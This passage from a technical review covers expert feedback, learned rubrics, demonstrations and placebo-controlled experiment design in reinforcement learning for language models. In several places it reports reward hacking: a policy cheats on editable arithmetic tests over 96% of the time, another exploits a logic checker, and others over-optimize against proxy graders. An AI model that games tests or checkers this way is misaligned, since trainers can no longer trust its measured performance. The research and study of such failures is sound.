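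where $p(c \mid x, y)$ is the probability that answer $y$ receives comment $c$. Suppose the original policy writes a compact answer 20% of the time and a wordy one 80% of the time, and that the comment "compact" follows 90% of the compact answers and 10% of the wordy ones. Asking for "compact" then raises the share of compact answers to 0.18/0.26, or 69%. The method keeps comments that mix praise and blame. But it doesn't rank them, so the user has to know which comment to ask for. In pilot experiments, Luo and colleagues report that it matched or beat GRPO.

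Training a model to imitate answers written with the help of feedback can also make worse choices more probable. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, show that this can happen with some common self-distillation objectives, even when the teacher earns more reward than the student. They propose a different objective that avoids this problem, and report better results than RLVR in science, mathematics and coding. The new objective is meant for several kinds of feedback, including expert corrections.

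### Updating a proxy with fresh critiques

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) uses a limited number of critiques to keep a reward model accurate while the policy changes. This reward model, the proxy, starts as the same language model as the policy, prompted to grade outputs. In one version of the method, training goes as follows.

1. Train the policy against the proxy's scores for 50 steps.
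2. Have the expert score about 100 new outputs.
3. If the expert's average score hasn't dropped significantly, go back to step 1.
4. If it has, stop, because the policy is now over-optimizing.
5. Collect expert critiques of fresh outputs, use them to update the proxy, and resume training.

Frequent checks are important because Ye and Benton found that over-optimization was difficult to reverse.

A stronger language model stood in for the human expert. In the first task, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 graded them. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for AI alignment research and planned a first experiment for each, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the plans. Each grader wrote a detailed critique and then gave a score from 0 to 100.

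Neither task had a checker, so the study measures how efficiently training can use expert feedback, not whether that feedback adds information beyond $V$. The grader's scores also define success, so the study can't show whether the grader's taste was good.

To find the maximum gain, Ye and Benton first trained each policy directly on the grader's scores. This used on the order of 100,000 scores and raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. The table shows what share of that gain other rewards recovered and how many fewer expert samples they used.

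| Reward | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy without feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Proxy prompted with rubrics based on critiques | Up to 35%, 50 times fewer | About 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Proxy fine-tuned on critiques, less data | About 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Proxy fine-tuned on critiques, more data | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

The rubric version used the stopping rule above. The fine-tuned proxies were more robust, so Ye and Benton updated them at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps instead. In the smallest story run, the grader critiqued 3,000 outputs before training and 1,500 more at each update.

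Putting the feedback into a prompt took few resources, but scores barely rose after the first update. On research plans, the rubrics did no better than the plain proxy. Few of the expert samples went into writing the rubrics. Each story rubric drew on ten critiques, while choosing the best three of 20 candidates took 800 graded stories. Human experts could save time by writing comments on only the ten and just scoring the 800.

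To choose between proxies, Ye and Benton measured how well each one's advantages correlated with the expert's on outputs for the same prompt. In theory, a small training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the expert's average score by about

$$\Delta J_{\text{exp}} \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{exp}}\, A_{\text{pr}}]$$

where $R_{\text{exp}}$ is the expert's score and $A_{\text{pr}}$ is the proxy's advantage. Any positive correlation should therefore lead to improvement. In practice, the formula mostly predicted gains even while the expert's score was falling. One possible reason is that outputs can suddenly become incoherent or far too long, which an estimate based on small steps doesn't anticipate. A trainer who checks only that the proxy still agrees with the expert on average may miss the point at which quality starts to fall.

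The study also tested whether the text of the critiques mattered. A proxy trained only on the grader's scores, with as much data as the largest critique run, led to over-optimization within 200 steps after every update. The proxy trained on critiques lasted much longer. This favors written feedback, but part of the advantage may come from the critique-trained proxy writing out its reasoning before scoring, which the score-only proxy didn't do.

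In the reverse test, which is cleaner, a proxy that learned from the critiques without the scores recovered about 80% of the gap. A proxy that had both recovered the same amount, so the scores added nothing measurable to the critiques.

Ye and Benton also tested whether experts have to keep critiquing new outputs as the policy trains. They took proxies from different stages of training and used each to train a new policy from the beginning. The proxies from the second and third rounds recovered the whole gap, but the first, which had learned only from critiques of the untrained policy's outputs, did not. All of them agreed with the expert about equally well at the start of training, but after several hundred steps the later ones agreed more. This suggests that experts need to see the faults that training produces, although the later proxies had also learned from more critiques.

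Each method had only one or two runs. The grader was a single model with one set of standards, yet its scores for the same story had a standard deviation of four to five points. Using human experts who disagree about what makes a good story could require many more samples.

### Demonstrations alongside a checker

People have already written large numbers of good texts, which a trainer can use without asking anyone for a critique. *Right in the Right Way* rewards outputs that both pass a check and resemble such texts:

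$$R = V \cdot D$$

A second model, the discriminator, estimates the probability $D$ that an output came from the demonstrations and not from the policy. Its training continues alongside the policy's. If a certain feature appears in a share $\rho$ of the demonstrations and a share $\pi$ of the policy's outputs, an ideal discriminator that sees only this feature gives

$$D = \frac{\rho}{\rho + \pi}$$

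Suppose 10% of human stories have an ominous tone. If 10% of the policy's stories do too, an ominous story gets $D = 0.5$. If the policy's share rises to 50%, $D$ falls to 0.17. The policy therefore loses reward for overusing a feature, even one the judge likes.

The method was tested against the same checker without demonstrations on three tasks.

| Task | Who wrote the demonstrations | Checker alone | Checker and demonstrations |
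|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | Programming contest participants | Similar accuracy, but rewrites whole programs | Accuracy rises from 50% to 65%, with edits of human size |
| Writing stories | Reddit users | Slightly more wins, but over half the stories are ominous | Wins against human stories rise from 2% to 22%, with a more human range of styles |
| Arithmetic with tests that the policy can edit | o4-mini, a language model | Cheats over 96% of the time | Cheats 1% of the time, and accuracy rises from 20% to 60% |

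In the bug-fixing task, both policies passed the tests about equally often, so the test results alone can't explain the difference in their edits. The prompt for both policies included an instruction not to rewrite everything, but only the policy with demonstrations followed it. However, a program can measure edit size, so a trainer who cared only about that could add it to the checker. Demonstrations are more useful when nobody can say exactly what makes the human version better.

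The story task had no true checker, so an LLM judge supplied $V$ by comparing each story with a human one. The result therefore compares demonstrations with a judge-only reward. It shows that the style the judge rewarded most was much narrower than the range of styles people write in.

The arithmetic task had a systematic false positive that a policy could learn to trigger. Cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell almost to zero, even though 10% of the demonstrations also contained cheating. The discriminator had probably learned to recognize it. Training the policy to imitate the demonstrations first, and then penalizing it for moving away from that starting point, didn't prevent cheating.

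Demonstrations didn't replace the checker. When the policy was trained on the discriminator's reward alone, it made small edits but fixed no more bugs than before. The discriminator also scores resemblance to the demonstrations rather than quality, so a fix better than any human one could receive a lower reward because it looked unusual. The score can also depend on the wrong feature. With full stories as input, it depended heavily on length, which made training unstable, so the researchers used summaries of plot, style and tone instead. None of the demonstrators were vetted experts, so the experiments don't show whether better examples would have helped more.

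### Rubrics learned from expert writing

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses published work by story writers and scientists with better credentials than Reddit users to improve an LLM judge, a method called RL-XAR.

Researchers removed a section from good scientific papers and had models write a replacement of similar length. When GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 compared the two versions, they preferred the model's in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases. When they used a rubric written by a model, they preferred the model's version every time. If the original sections are better, training on these judgments would teach a policy to write worse.

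RL-XAR uses the original human-written sections to correct the judge. One model writes rubrics from a prompt, and another repeatedly revises that prompt to raise the human section's score relative to the model-written section's. Training used only eight papers, and validation used five. On the validation papers, the human sections went from an average of 4.2 points behind to 2.8 points ahead. The early rubrics listed the paper's contents, which favored sections that tried to summarize everything, while the later ones gave credit for leaving things out.

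A rubric trained this way might only detect signs of human authorship. When Li and colleagues tested this, the human lead over GPT-5.6 was 1.39 points for high-quality papers and 0.37 for low-quality ones, so the rubrics seem to measure quality at least in part.

The researchers then used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-27B on the learned rubrics. On a scale where the human text scores 10, the model's score rose from 2.8 to 8.2 for story continuations, but only from 2.7 to 4.0 for Wikipedia sections, possibly because the judge used in training was too weak.

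For scientific papers, they repeated the process, learning new rubrics from the trained policy's remaining faults. After the first round, the policy scored 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained on, but its score on the new ones had fallen from 10.4 to 7.0. Training on both sets brought the score on the new rubrics back to 10.4. As in Ye and Benton's study, the decline showed up under the updated reward but not under the fixed one.

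In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the trained model to the untrained one by 16 to 2 for paper sections and 19 to 1 for stories. These margins are too large to be chance, but the researchers knew what kind of writing their method was meant to produce. The main comparisons are also with the untrained model, so they don't show how much the expert texts contributed. Measuring that would require training another model on an ordinary judge's scores.

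The learned rubrics missed some simple faults. After training, the story-writing model's sentences averaged 27 words, compared with 13 before training and 17 in the human texts. The researchers added a program that compares sentence length, punctuation and similar features with the human original. The average then fell to about 20 words, and the rubric score stayed at 8.2. In this case, an expert's text improved the automatic check without anyone having to read the model's outputs.

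## How to design the comparison

The training experiments described so far leave the expert's contribution uncertain because each lacked at least one control. Vanguard's study, for example, had no run in which the same judge scored the rewrites without the experts' criteria. A two-stage experiment could include the missing controls. The first stage needs no training and tests whether experts can identify the better outputs among those that pass the check. The second trains several policies that differ only in their reward, and tests whether expert feedback improves a policy more than cheaper alternatives do.

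### Choosing among outputs that pass

The first stage has five steps.

1. For each prompt, sample outputs until four have passed the check. Drop prompts that the policy can hardly ever solve.
2. Have an expert panel pick the best of the four.
3. Have a program pick one of the four at random.
4. Have a second panel accept or reject both picks without knowing which is which.
5. Compare the two acceptance rates.

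All four outputs have the same verdict $V$, and both picks answer the same prompt, so neither the checker nor prompt difficulty can explain a difference in acceptance. The result is also easier to interpret than an estimate of $I(Q;E \mid V)$ in bits, because it measures how much quality rises when someone acts on the expert's opinion.

In the worked example with 100 outputs, half of the passing outputs were good and the expert was right 85% of the time. Suppose the expert picks an output that looks good whenever there is one. If the four outputs vary independently, at least one looks good in 94% of cases, and the expert's pick is good in 81% (0.9375 × 0.85 + 0.0625 × 0.15), compared with 50% for a random pick. If the second panel is also right 85% of the time, its errors shrink the measured difference from 31 points to 21. This stage can be small, because about 80 prompts would give an 80%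 chance of detecting a 21-point difference.

An LLM judge can pick from the same four outputs, and the second panel can grade its pick too. If the expert's picks do no better than the judge's, the expert may still be useful, because the two may make different mistakes. To test this, the panel can also grade a third pick that is based on both opinions.

If both panels are biased toward long answers, the expert's picks will win even if longer answers are no better. Comparing the lengths of the picks would help expose this bias.

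If the expert's picks do no better than random ones, there are at least four possible reasons.

| Possible reason | How to check |
|---|---|
| The four outputs are about equally good | Have the second panel grade all four for some prompts, and see whether it accepts nearly all or nearly none |
| The first panel misses the differences | Plant outputs with known faults and count how often the panel picks them |
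| The second panel grades unreliably | Plant the same faults, and have the panel grade some outputs twice |
| The two panels want different things | Have both explain their verdicts on outputs where they disagree |

If both panels catch the planted faults and agree on what they want, a null result shows that experts can do little to improve the ranking of this policy's passing outputs. A trainer who planned to use expert scores to improve that ranking should probably drop that plan.

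But a null result applies only to passing outputs. An expert could still identify near misses among failing outputs or explain how to fix them. The result also may not hold after more training, when the policy's outputs may pass the check for worse reasons. The test can also miss rare but serious faults. If one passing output in 100 recommends a dangerous dose, an expert who always avoids it raises acceptance by at most one percentage point.

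### Five training arms

An arm is a set of training runs with the same reward and different random seeds (the numbers that determine which outputs the policy samples). All arms start from the same policy and use the same group size, number of steps, and prompts, except that the budget arm adds some new prompts.

| Arm | Reward | What its difference from the expert arm isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | $V$ alone | The total effect of adding the expert signal, whatever the cause |
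| Expert | $V$ plus the expert signal | – |
| Placebo | $V$ plus the expert scores, shuffled within each prompt | Whether it matters which output got which score |
| Judge | $V$ plus the same LLM judge without expert input | What the expert adds to the judge's own opinion |
| Budget | $V$, with the expert budget spent on better checks or more tasks | Whether expert feedback is the better purchase |

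To create the placebo, a program should shuffle each prompt's scores separately among the outputs that pass and those that fail. This preserves the spread of the scores, their average for each prompt and any information they share with the verdict. It removes only the link between score and quality among outputs with the same verdict, which $I(Q;E \mid V)$ measures.

The table shows the effect on the GRPO advantages for the odd-number problem, using the gated reward with $a = 0.4$. In the shuffle shown, the flawed rollout C receives the expert's score for the sound rollout A.

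| Rollout | Checker | Expert | Placebo, one shuffle | Placebo, average of all shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound pairing | +0.58 | +1.35 | +0.36 | +0.47 |
| B: guess from a pattern | +0.58 | +0.36 | −0.30 | +0.47 |
| C: two errors cancel | +0.58 | −0.30 | +1.35 | +0.47 |
| F: sound pairing, wrong total | −1.73 | −1.40 | −1.40 | −1.40 |

On average, the placebo pushes the policy in the same direction as the answer key, but about a fifth less strongly and with added noise, so the placebo arm may end up worse than the checker arm. If it does, the gap between the expert and placebo arms overstates what a trainer gains by hiring experts, and the gap between the expert and checker arms is a better estimate of that gain.

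If a reward model supplies the expert signal, the program should shuffle the model's scores rather than its training labels. A reward model trained on shuffled labels would give nearly every output the same score, so the placebo would lose the scores' variation as well as their content. For written critiques, the equivalent placebo is to show the policy a critique that reached the same verdict on a different output for the same prompt.

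The judge arm should be a fair comparison for the expert arm. A trainer can test the judge without criteria and with a model-written rubric, then keep whichever works better on separate prompts. The judge's scores should vary within groups about as much as the expert scores; otherwise, one signal would have more influence on the update. If the expert arm uses a reward model trained on expert labels, the judge arm should train the same reward model on labels from a language model.

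In the budget arm, experts may write tests, correct answer keys or set new problems, but they don't judge outputs. The team should decide how to spend this arm's budget before seeing any results. It should also put the same effort into tuning each arm's settings. If it tries ten weights for the expert signal and only one for the judge's, some of the expert arm's lead will come from the extra tuning.

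None of these arms shows how well expert feedback works without the checker. That takes a sixth arm with the expert signal as the whole reward, and it is necessary if the claim is that the two signals work better together than apart. Suppose experts accept 40% of outputs from the untrained policy, 50% after training on the checker, 46% after training on the expert signal and 62% after training on both. The expert signal then adds 6 points alone and 12 alongside the checker. The interaction is the difference:

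$$(62 - 50) - (46 - 40) = 6$$

Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model gives a reason to expect a positive interaction, because even a rough measure of the neglected qualities lets the trainer reward the measured one more strongly. A negative interaction would suggest that the model learns mostly the same thing from both signals. Detecting an interaction takes about twice as many gradings per arm as detecting a simple difference of the same size, because the estimate combines the errors of four averages instead of two. A trainer who would never drop the checker can leave this arm out.

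### Why the placebo matters

A policy can improve even when its rewards contain no information about quality. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, replacing the answer key with progressively worse rewards. The policy solved 49.4% of MATH-500 problems before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
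| The untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| The model's most common answer, on problems where it is wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

If researchers trained this model on an expert's scores without a placebo, they could report a 20-point gain even if the scores were meaningless. But the effect depends heavily on the model. The same rewards rarely helped Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse.

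Researchers disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues point to the model's existing tendency to write Python code in its solutions. Before training, 65% of its solutions included code, which it had no way to run, and those solutions were right far more often than the others. Random rewards raised the share to over 90%. They attribute this increase to GRPO's clipping, which limits each change in a token's probability in proportion to its current value. With a typical clip ratio of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1, while a token with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Random rewards might therefore strengthen whatever the policy already tends to do. When they turned clipping off, accuracy rose or fell depending on the random seed.

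In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often rose without it. They calculate that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. A strong Llama model distilled from a reasoning model also improved under random rewards in their tests.

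Their own account starts from how often the policy is already right. In a group of $G$ rollouts with $n_c$ correct ones, a coin toss costs the correct rollouts an average of

$$\frac{n_c\,(G - n_c)}{G}$$

in advantage, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. With 16 rollouts, the loss is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. Strong policies therefore suffer less from random rewards. But this loss is exactly the advantage that accurate rewards would have given the correct rollouts, so random rewards still give them no advantage on average. The formula explains why strong models come to less harm better than it explains why they improve.

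Another explanation is that the model had seen the test problems during pre-training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains from random rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not on a Llama model, and attributes this to contaminated data. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) found that training the Qwen model on incorrect answers made it more confident in the correct answers to MATH-500 problems but worse at predicting the text of the problems, which suggests recall more than reasoning. They traced the recall to a few middle layers and could strengthen or weaken it by rescaling certain neurons there.

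On LiveMathBench, whose problems had not leaked, the gain was marginal. Accuracy improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, so Yan and colleagues suspect that better formatting caused the gain. Results on AIME 2025, a contest held after the models' training data ends, are consistent with those on LiveMathBench. In Shao and colleagues' tests on AIME 2025, true rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

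Part of the gain may also come from a starting score that was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported much lower scores for the untrained models than official or standardized evaluations had. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when tested properly.

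The latest of these studies shows that contamination can't fully explain the gains from random rewards. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems and versions of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its original training. For the version saved at the end of the main pre-training phase, true rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. For a slightly later version, which had also been trained on some more specialized data, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points.

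Mao and colleagues also trained these two versions on identical outputs with identical random rewards, and the later one gained more. In another test, they replaced the problems with random tokens. One run's accuracy still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a math problem, but no run rose above 23% without it. So the gain seems to depend on what the starting model can nearly do and what the prompt brings out, rather than on the rewards.

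None of these studies added random scores to a working checker. The checker may already produce most of the improvement that random rewards would, so the placebo arm could match the checker arm. A placebo is probably most important where the expert signal is the only reward, as in DeepSeek's training on proofs.

The differences between models are also a reason to repeat the experiment with a second model family. Bansal, Gunjal, Ding, Tkachenko and their colleagues all trained Qwen models in their experiments on rubrics.

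### Measuring the outcome

The main outcome should be the share of outputs accepted by experts who gave no feedback during training. If the same experts gave feedback and graded the outputs, the policy would get credit for learning their personal tastes. The graders shouldn't use the training rubric either, because they would then overlook whatever it leaves out.

Graders shouldn't know which arm an output came from, and each should read the same number of outputs from each arm. If a grader who accepts 60% of outputs reads mostly expert-arm outputs and one who accepts 40% reads mostly checker-arm outputs, two equally good policies could have very different acceptance rates. Including some human-written work, as METR did, shows how strict the graders are.

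A second outcome is accuracy on new tasks that a program can check. This shows whether the policy became less accurate as it learned to produce answers the experts prefer. It can also test, without a grader, whether a method is sound. For example, rollout B's guess of 100² would be wrong for the sum of the odd numbers from 101 to 299, while rollout A's pairing would give the right answer, 20,000.

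The tasks need to be new because the model may have memorized problems in its training data. Yan and colleagues describe a test for this: show the model only the beginning of a benchmark problem and see whether it can complete the text and answer correctly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-8B both showed signs of memorization, while Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2 did not. Problems written after the model's training data ends are safer than older benchmarks, even those on which the test finds no signs of memorization.

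Answers from all arms also need to be extracted by the same program, which should accept more than one format. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, compared released models before and after RLVR on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics. On one question, the original model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", and the trained one put "B" in a box. Both were right, but a program that reads only boxes counted only the second answer. On 500 such questions, the measured gain was 30.6 points with that program and 9.8 points with one that could also find answers in the text.

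Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, 82% of the reported gain disappeared in this way. When Lyu had language models read the answers instead, the figure was 77%. Format explained almost none of the gain for a 32-billion-parameter pair. Still, an expert rubric that rewards clear presentation could easily change where a policy puts its answer, which would make the expert arm look better than it is. If the researchers save every output, they can check for this later without retraining.

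Finally, the comparison should measure how quality changes during training. In one run that Gupta and Joshi review, a policy trained against a logic checker began to exploit it at about step 250. By step 500, the measured reward exceeded the true reward by 3.5 points on a ten-point scale. A comparison at step 200 would have been too early to reveal the problem. Experts should therefore grade a sample from each arm at several points in training. With 200 gradings, an acceptance rate near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a collapse but not a slow decline.

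### How many gradings

Suppose experts accept 50% of the checker arm's outputs, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 55%. The number of independent gradings per arm is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two acceptance rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80% power). With 0.50 and 0.55, $n$ is about 1,560, or 7,800 gradings for five arms. A rise to 60% would take only about 385 per arm, because doubling the difference cuts the number to roughly a quarter.

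These figures refer to the rate at which experts accept outputs, which changes less than true quality because experts make mistakes. If graders are right 85% of the time on good and bad outputs alike, a 5-point rise in the share of good outputs raises acceptance by only 3.5 points, which takes about 3,200 gradings per arm to detect.

Grading several outputs for the same prompt gives less information than grading outputs for different prompts, because some prompts are easy and others hard. If each arm answers its own set of prompts, with $m$ outputs for each, the required number grows by a factor of

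$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between verdicts on outputs for the same prompt. With four outputs per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.9, so 1,560 gradings become about 2,960.

This correlation helps if every arm gets the same prompts, because prompt difficulty then cancels out of the difference between arms. If verdicts on two outputs for the same prompt correlate at 0.3, whether the outputs come from the same arm or different arms, the required number of gradings falls to about 1,090 per arm. The reduction is smaller if the expert signal helps much more on some prompts than on others.

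### How many training runs

More gradings make the estimate for a particular trained policy more precise, but another run with the same reward and a different seed would produce a different policy. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation between such runs, $R$ the number of runs per arm, and $n$ the total number of gradings per arm. If $p$ is the acceptance rate, the standard error of the difference between two arms is about

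$$\sqrt{2\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{R} + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}\right)}$$

If runs differ by a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a 5-point rise with 80% power takes the following numbers.

| Runs per arm | Gradings needed per arm |
|---|---|
| 2 | No number is enough |
| 3 | About 9,500 |
| 5 | About 3,100 |
| 10 | About 2,100 |

The true requirements are somewhat higher, because the researchers have to estimate the standard deviation from the same few runs.

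Published estimates of this variation differ widely. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 5 points and calculates that each arm needs 16 runs to detect a 5-point gain, 44 to detect a 3-point gain and about 99 to detect a 2-point gain. *QLPO* (2026) measured only 0.4 to 0.7 points, perhaps partly because it averages accuracy over five benchmarks, but this was still as large as the accuracy difference between the two methods it compared. These figures are for accuracy on tasks with known answers, and expert acceptance may vary more or less.

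A comparison that uses only one training seed can mislead. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) trained a new method and ordinary GRPO with three seeds each. On the first attempt, the new method solved more problems than GRPO with only one of the three seeds, the one used for the main experiment. With 256 attempts per problem, it led with all three, so its real benefit was in the variety of its solutions. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), accuracy varied by 7.7 points across three seeds, more than it changed with any adjustment to the data or training recipe in the study. The length of the model's reasoning hardly varied across the same seeds.

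The placebo arm may need the most runs. Mao and colleagues found an average gain of 26.8 points with random rewards, but almost all of it came from four of eight runs, so a single run could have shown a large placebo effect or none. Arms that use a judge may also be unstable. In another study reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, five of ten runs against a yes-or-no judge collapsed, mostly into empty outputs.

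Using the same set of seeds in every arm can reduce this noise without adding runs. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained models with GRPO and a new method, using the same three seeds for both. For the smaller model, each method's accuracy had a standard deviation of about half a point across seeds. The new method's lead was 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points, which is a standard deviation of 0.17, compared with about 0.76 if the seeds had been unrelated. If shared seeds removed three quarters of the run-to-run variance in the table above, three runs per arm would need about 2,000 gradings instead of 9,500. But expert and placebo runs may diverge faster than runs of two similar methods, so researchers shouldn't count on this reduction until they have seen it. The safest plan is to repeat the checker arm a few times first and base the number of runs on the measured variation.

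### Choosing a checkpoint

Testing several saved versions of the policy (checkpoints) and reporting the best score inflates the result, because the best of several noisy scores is probably high partly by luck. Researchers may be tempted to do this because quality often peaks before training ends.

In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to follow complex instructions, using an LLM judge with criteria that experts had curated. They scored ten checkpoints on the same 81 prompts and reported the best one, from step 25. Its average score was 0.795, compared with 0.756 before training ($p = 0.032$). They warn that this $p$-value doesn't account for selecting the best checkpoint and that they had no separate test set.

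Rao and Callison-Burch's figures imply a standard error of about 0.017 for the gain. If training had achieved nothing and the ten checkpoints' errors were independent, the best checkpoint would still show a gain of about 0.026 on average, or two thirds of the reported 0.039. The actual bias from picking the best checkpoint is probably smaller, because the ten scores share the same prompts and the same starting score. When they sampled new outputs and used a different judge, the gain fell to 0.023, which could easily be chance ($p = 0.24$). Because they changed both at once, we can't tell which caused the drop.

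Selecting the best checkpoint from each run can also distort a comparison between arms. An arm whose quality fluctuates more between checkpoints gains more from this selection, so an unstable expert signal could look better than a stable one. Researchers can either fix the training step in advance or choose each run's checkpoint on one set of prompts and grade it on another, but every arm must follow the same rule. They should also report the average over all runs, including those that collapsed.

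### Reading the results

Two arms may not be equally good even if the difference between them isn't statistically significant, since the experiment may have been too small to detect a real one. The researchers should therefore decide beforehand the largest difference they would treat as negligible in practice. This margin depends mainly on what the expert feedback costs.

Suppose the margin is 5 points. With 1,560 independent gradings per arm and no variation between runs, the 95% confidence interval extends about 3.5 points either side of the measured difference. If the expert arm leads by 1 point, the interval runs from −2.5 to 4.5, which is inside the margin, so the researchers can conclude there is no useful difference. If it leads by 2 points, the interval runs from −1.5 to 5.5, and the result is inconclusive. With a margin of 2 points, ruling out a useful difference would take about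 4,800 gradings per arm even if the measured difference were zero.

Comparing the expert arm with four others creates four chances of a false positive. If any one of the differences would count as a finding, the usual correction is to divide the 5% threshold by four, which raises the requirement from 1,560 gradings per arm to about 2,220. No correction is needed if the researchers credit the experts only when the expert arm beats the checker, placebo and judge arms, because all three results would have to be positive. However, detecting all three differences is less likely than detecting any one of them.

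In the table below, "equal" means the whole interval lies inside the margin, and "above" means the whole interval lies above zero. A lead can count as "above" and still be too small to matter.

| Result | Reading |
|---|---|
| Expert arm above all four others | The content of the expert's judgement improved the policy, and no alternative tested was a better purchase |
| Expert and placebo equal, both above checker | The gain came from extra variation in the rewards, not from the judgement |
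| Expert and judge equal, both above placebo | The judge's own knowledge was enough |
| Expert above checker, placebo and judge, but not above budget | The feedback was informative and usable, but better checks or more tasks may be worth as much |
| Expert above placebo but equal to checker | The content helped, but noise in the scores cancelled the benefit; a lower weight or more graders per output might help |
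| Expert equal to checker, although experts picked better outputs in the first stage | The experts saw differences that the reward model, the judge or GRPO didn't pass on to the policy |
| Expert equal to checker, and the experts' picks were no better than random | There is no sign of useful information about passing outputs |
| Expert above checker early in training, below it later | The policy over-optimized against the expert signal; stop sooner or collect fresh feedback |
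| Expert above checker in blind grading, below it on fresh checkable tasks | The policy gave up correctness for other qualities, and whether that is an improvement depends on the target quality $Q$ |

If two model families produce different patterns, the researchers should report each family's results separately. Averaging a large gain in one family with no gain in the other would suggest a moderate benefit that neither family showed.

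## When the extra information is worth its price

Expert feedback can improve a policy and still not be worth its price. A trainer should buy it only while another dollar spent on it is likely to raise target quality more than a dollar spent on the best alternative, which might be more tasks with answer keys, better tests, more computation or an LLM judge. Measuring the feedback's information in bits isn't enough to decide this, because a review can supply information that doesn't change what anyone does.

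### The value of one review

Suppose someone must decide whether to use each output that passed the check. A good output is worth 1, a bad one is worth −1, and an unused one is worth 0. In the worked example with 100 outputs, half of the passing outputs are good, so using all of them is worth 0 on average, the same as using none. An expert who is right 85% of the time approves half of them, and 85% of the approved ones are good. Using only the approved outputs is worth 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.35 on average per output reviewed.

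If 90% of passing outputs are good, the same expert's verdict still provides 0.15 bits per output, but it is worth nothing. Even among the outputs that the expert rejects, 61% are good, so the best decision is to use them anyway. When a share $g$ of the outputs is good and the expert is right with probability $a$, the value of a review is

$$g a - (1-g)(1-a) - \max(0,\, 2g - 1)$$

The first two terms are the value of following the expert, and the last is the value of the best decision without the expert. The result is negative whenever $g$ is above $a$ or below $1-a$. In those cases ignoring the expert is better, so the review is worth 0.

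The value of a review also depends on how much harm a bad output does. Suppose 90% of outputs are good, but a bad one loses 10 because it recommends a dangerous dose. Using every output now loses an average of 0.1 per output, while following the expert gains 0.62. The expert is the same as before and still provides 0.15 bits, but the review, which was worthless in the earlier case, is now very useful.

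A good LLM judge lowers the value of an expert. If the judge is right on 92% of the passing outputs in the worked example, the expert, who is right on 85%, adds 0.12 bits of information per output. But the expert never changes the decision, because the judge is more likely to be right whenever the two disagree. If the judge is right 70% of the time, adding the expert raises the value from 0.20 to 0.35.

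### What experts cost

Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train models, pays them \$105 an hour on average, according to CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* (2026). One listing offers up to \$350 an hour for expertise in psychiatry, while generalists who check search results earn \$50.

At the average rate, a grading that takes 20 minutes costs \$35. The 1,560 gradings needed to detect a 5-point rise in acceptance would then cost about \$54,600 per arm, or \$273,000 for five arms. If psychiatrists did the grading at the top rate, one arm would cost \$182,000. Comparisons in GDPval took over an hour each, so each would cost more than \$105 at the average rate.

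The buyer pays more than the expert receives. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mercor pays out more than \$1 million a day and takes in revenue at a rate of more than \$500 million a year. If both figures are roughly accurate, customers pay about \$1.37 for every dollar that reaches an expert, so a grading that earns the expert \$35 costs the customer about \$48. This estimate is rough because both figures are lower limits.

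Developers also have to check the work they buy. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats annotators much as Holmstrom treats employees. The developer can't see how careful they are and has to base their pay on imperfect monitoring, which gives a worse result than perfect monitoring would. Paying more also doesn't make experts agree. Mercor once hired comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon*, a humor magazine, to write jokes and rubrics for a model. Mercor's chief executive told Gold that this was difficult because people find different things funny, and that such work needs experts who know how humor varies from place to place. A developer who wants to cover several standards may have to pay for several panels of experts.

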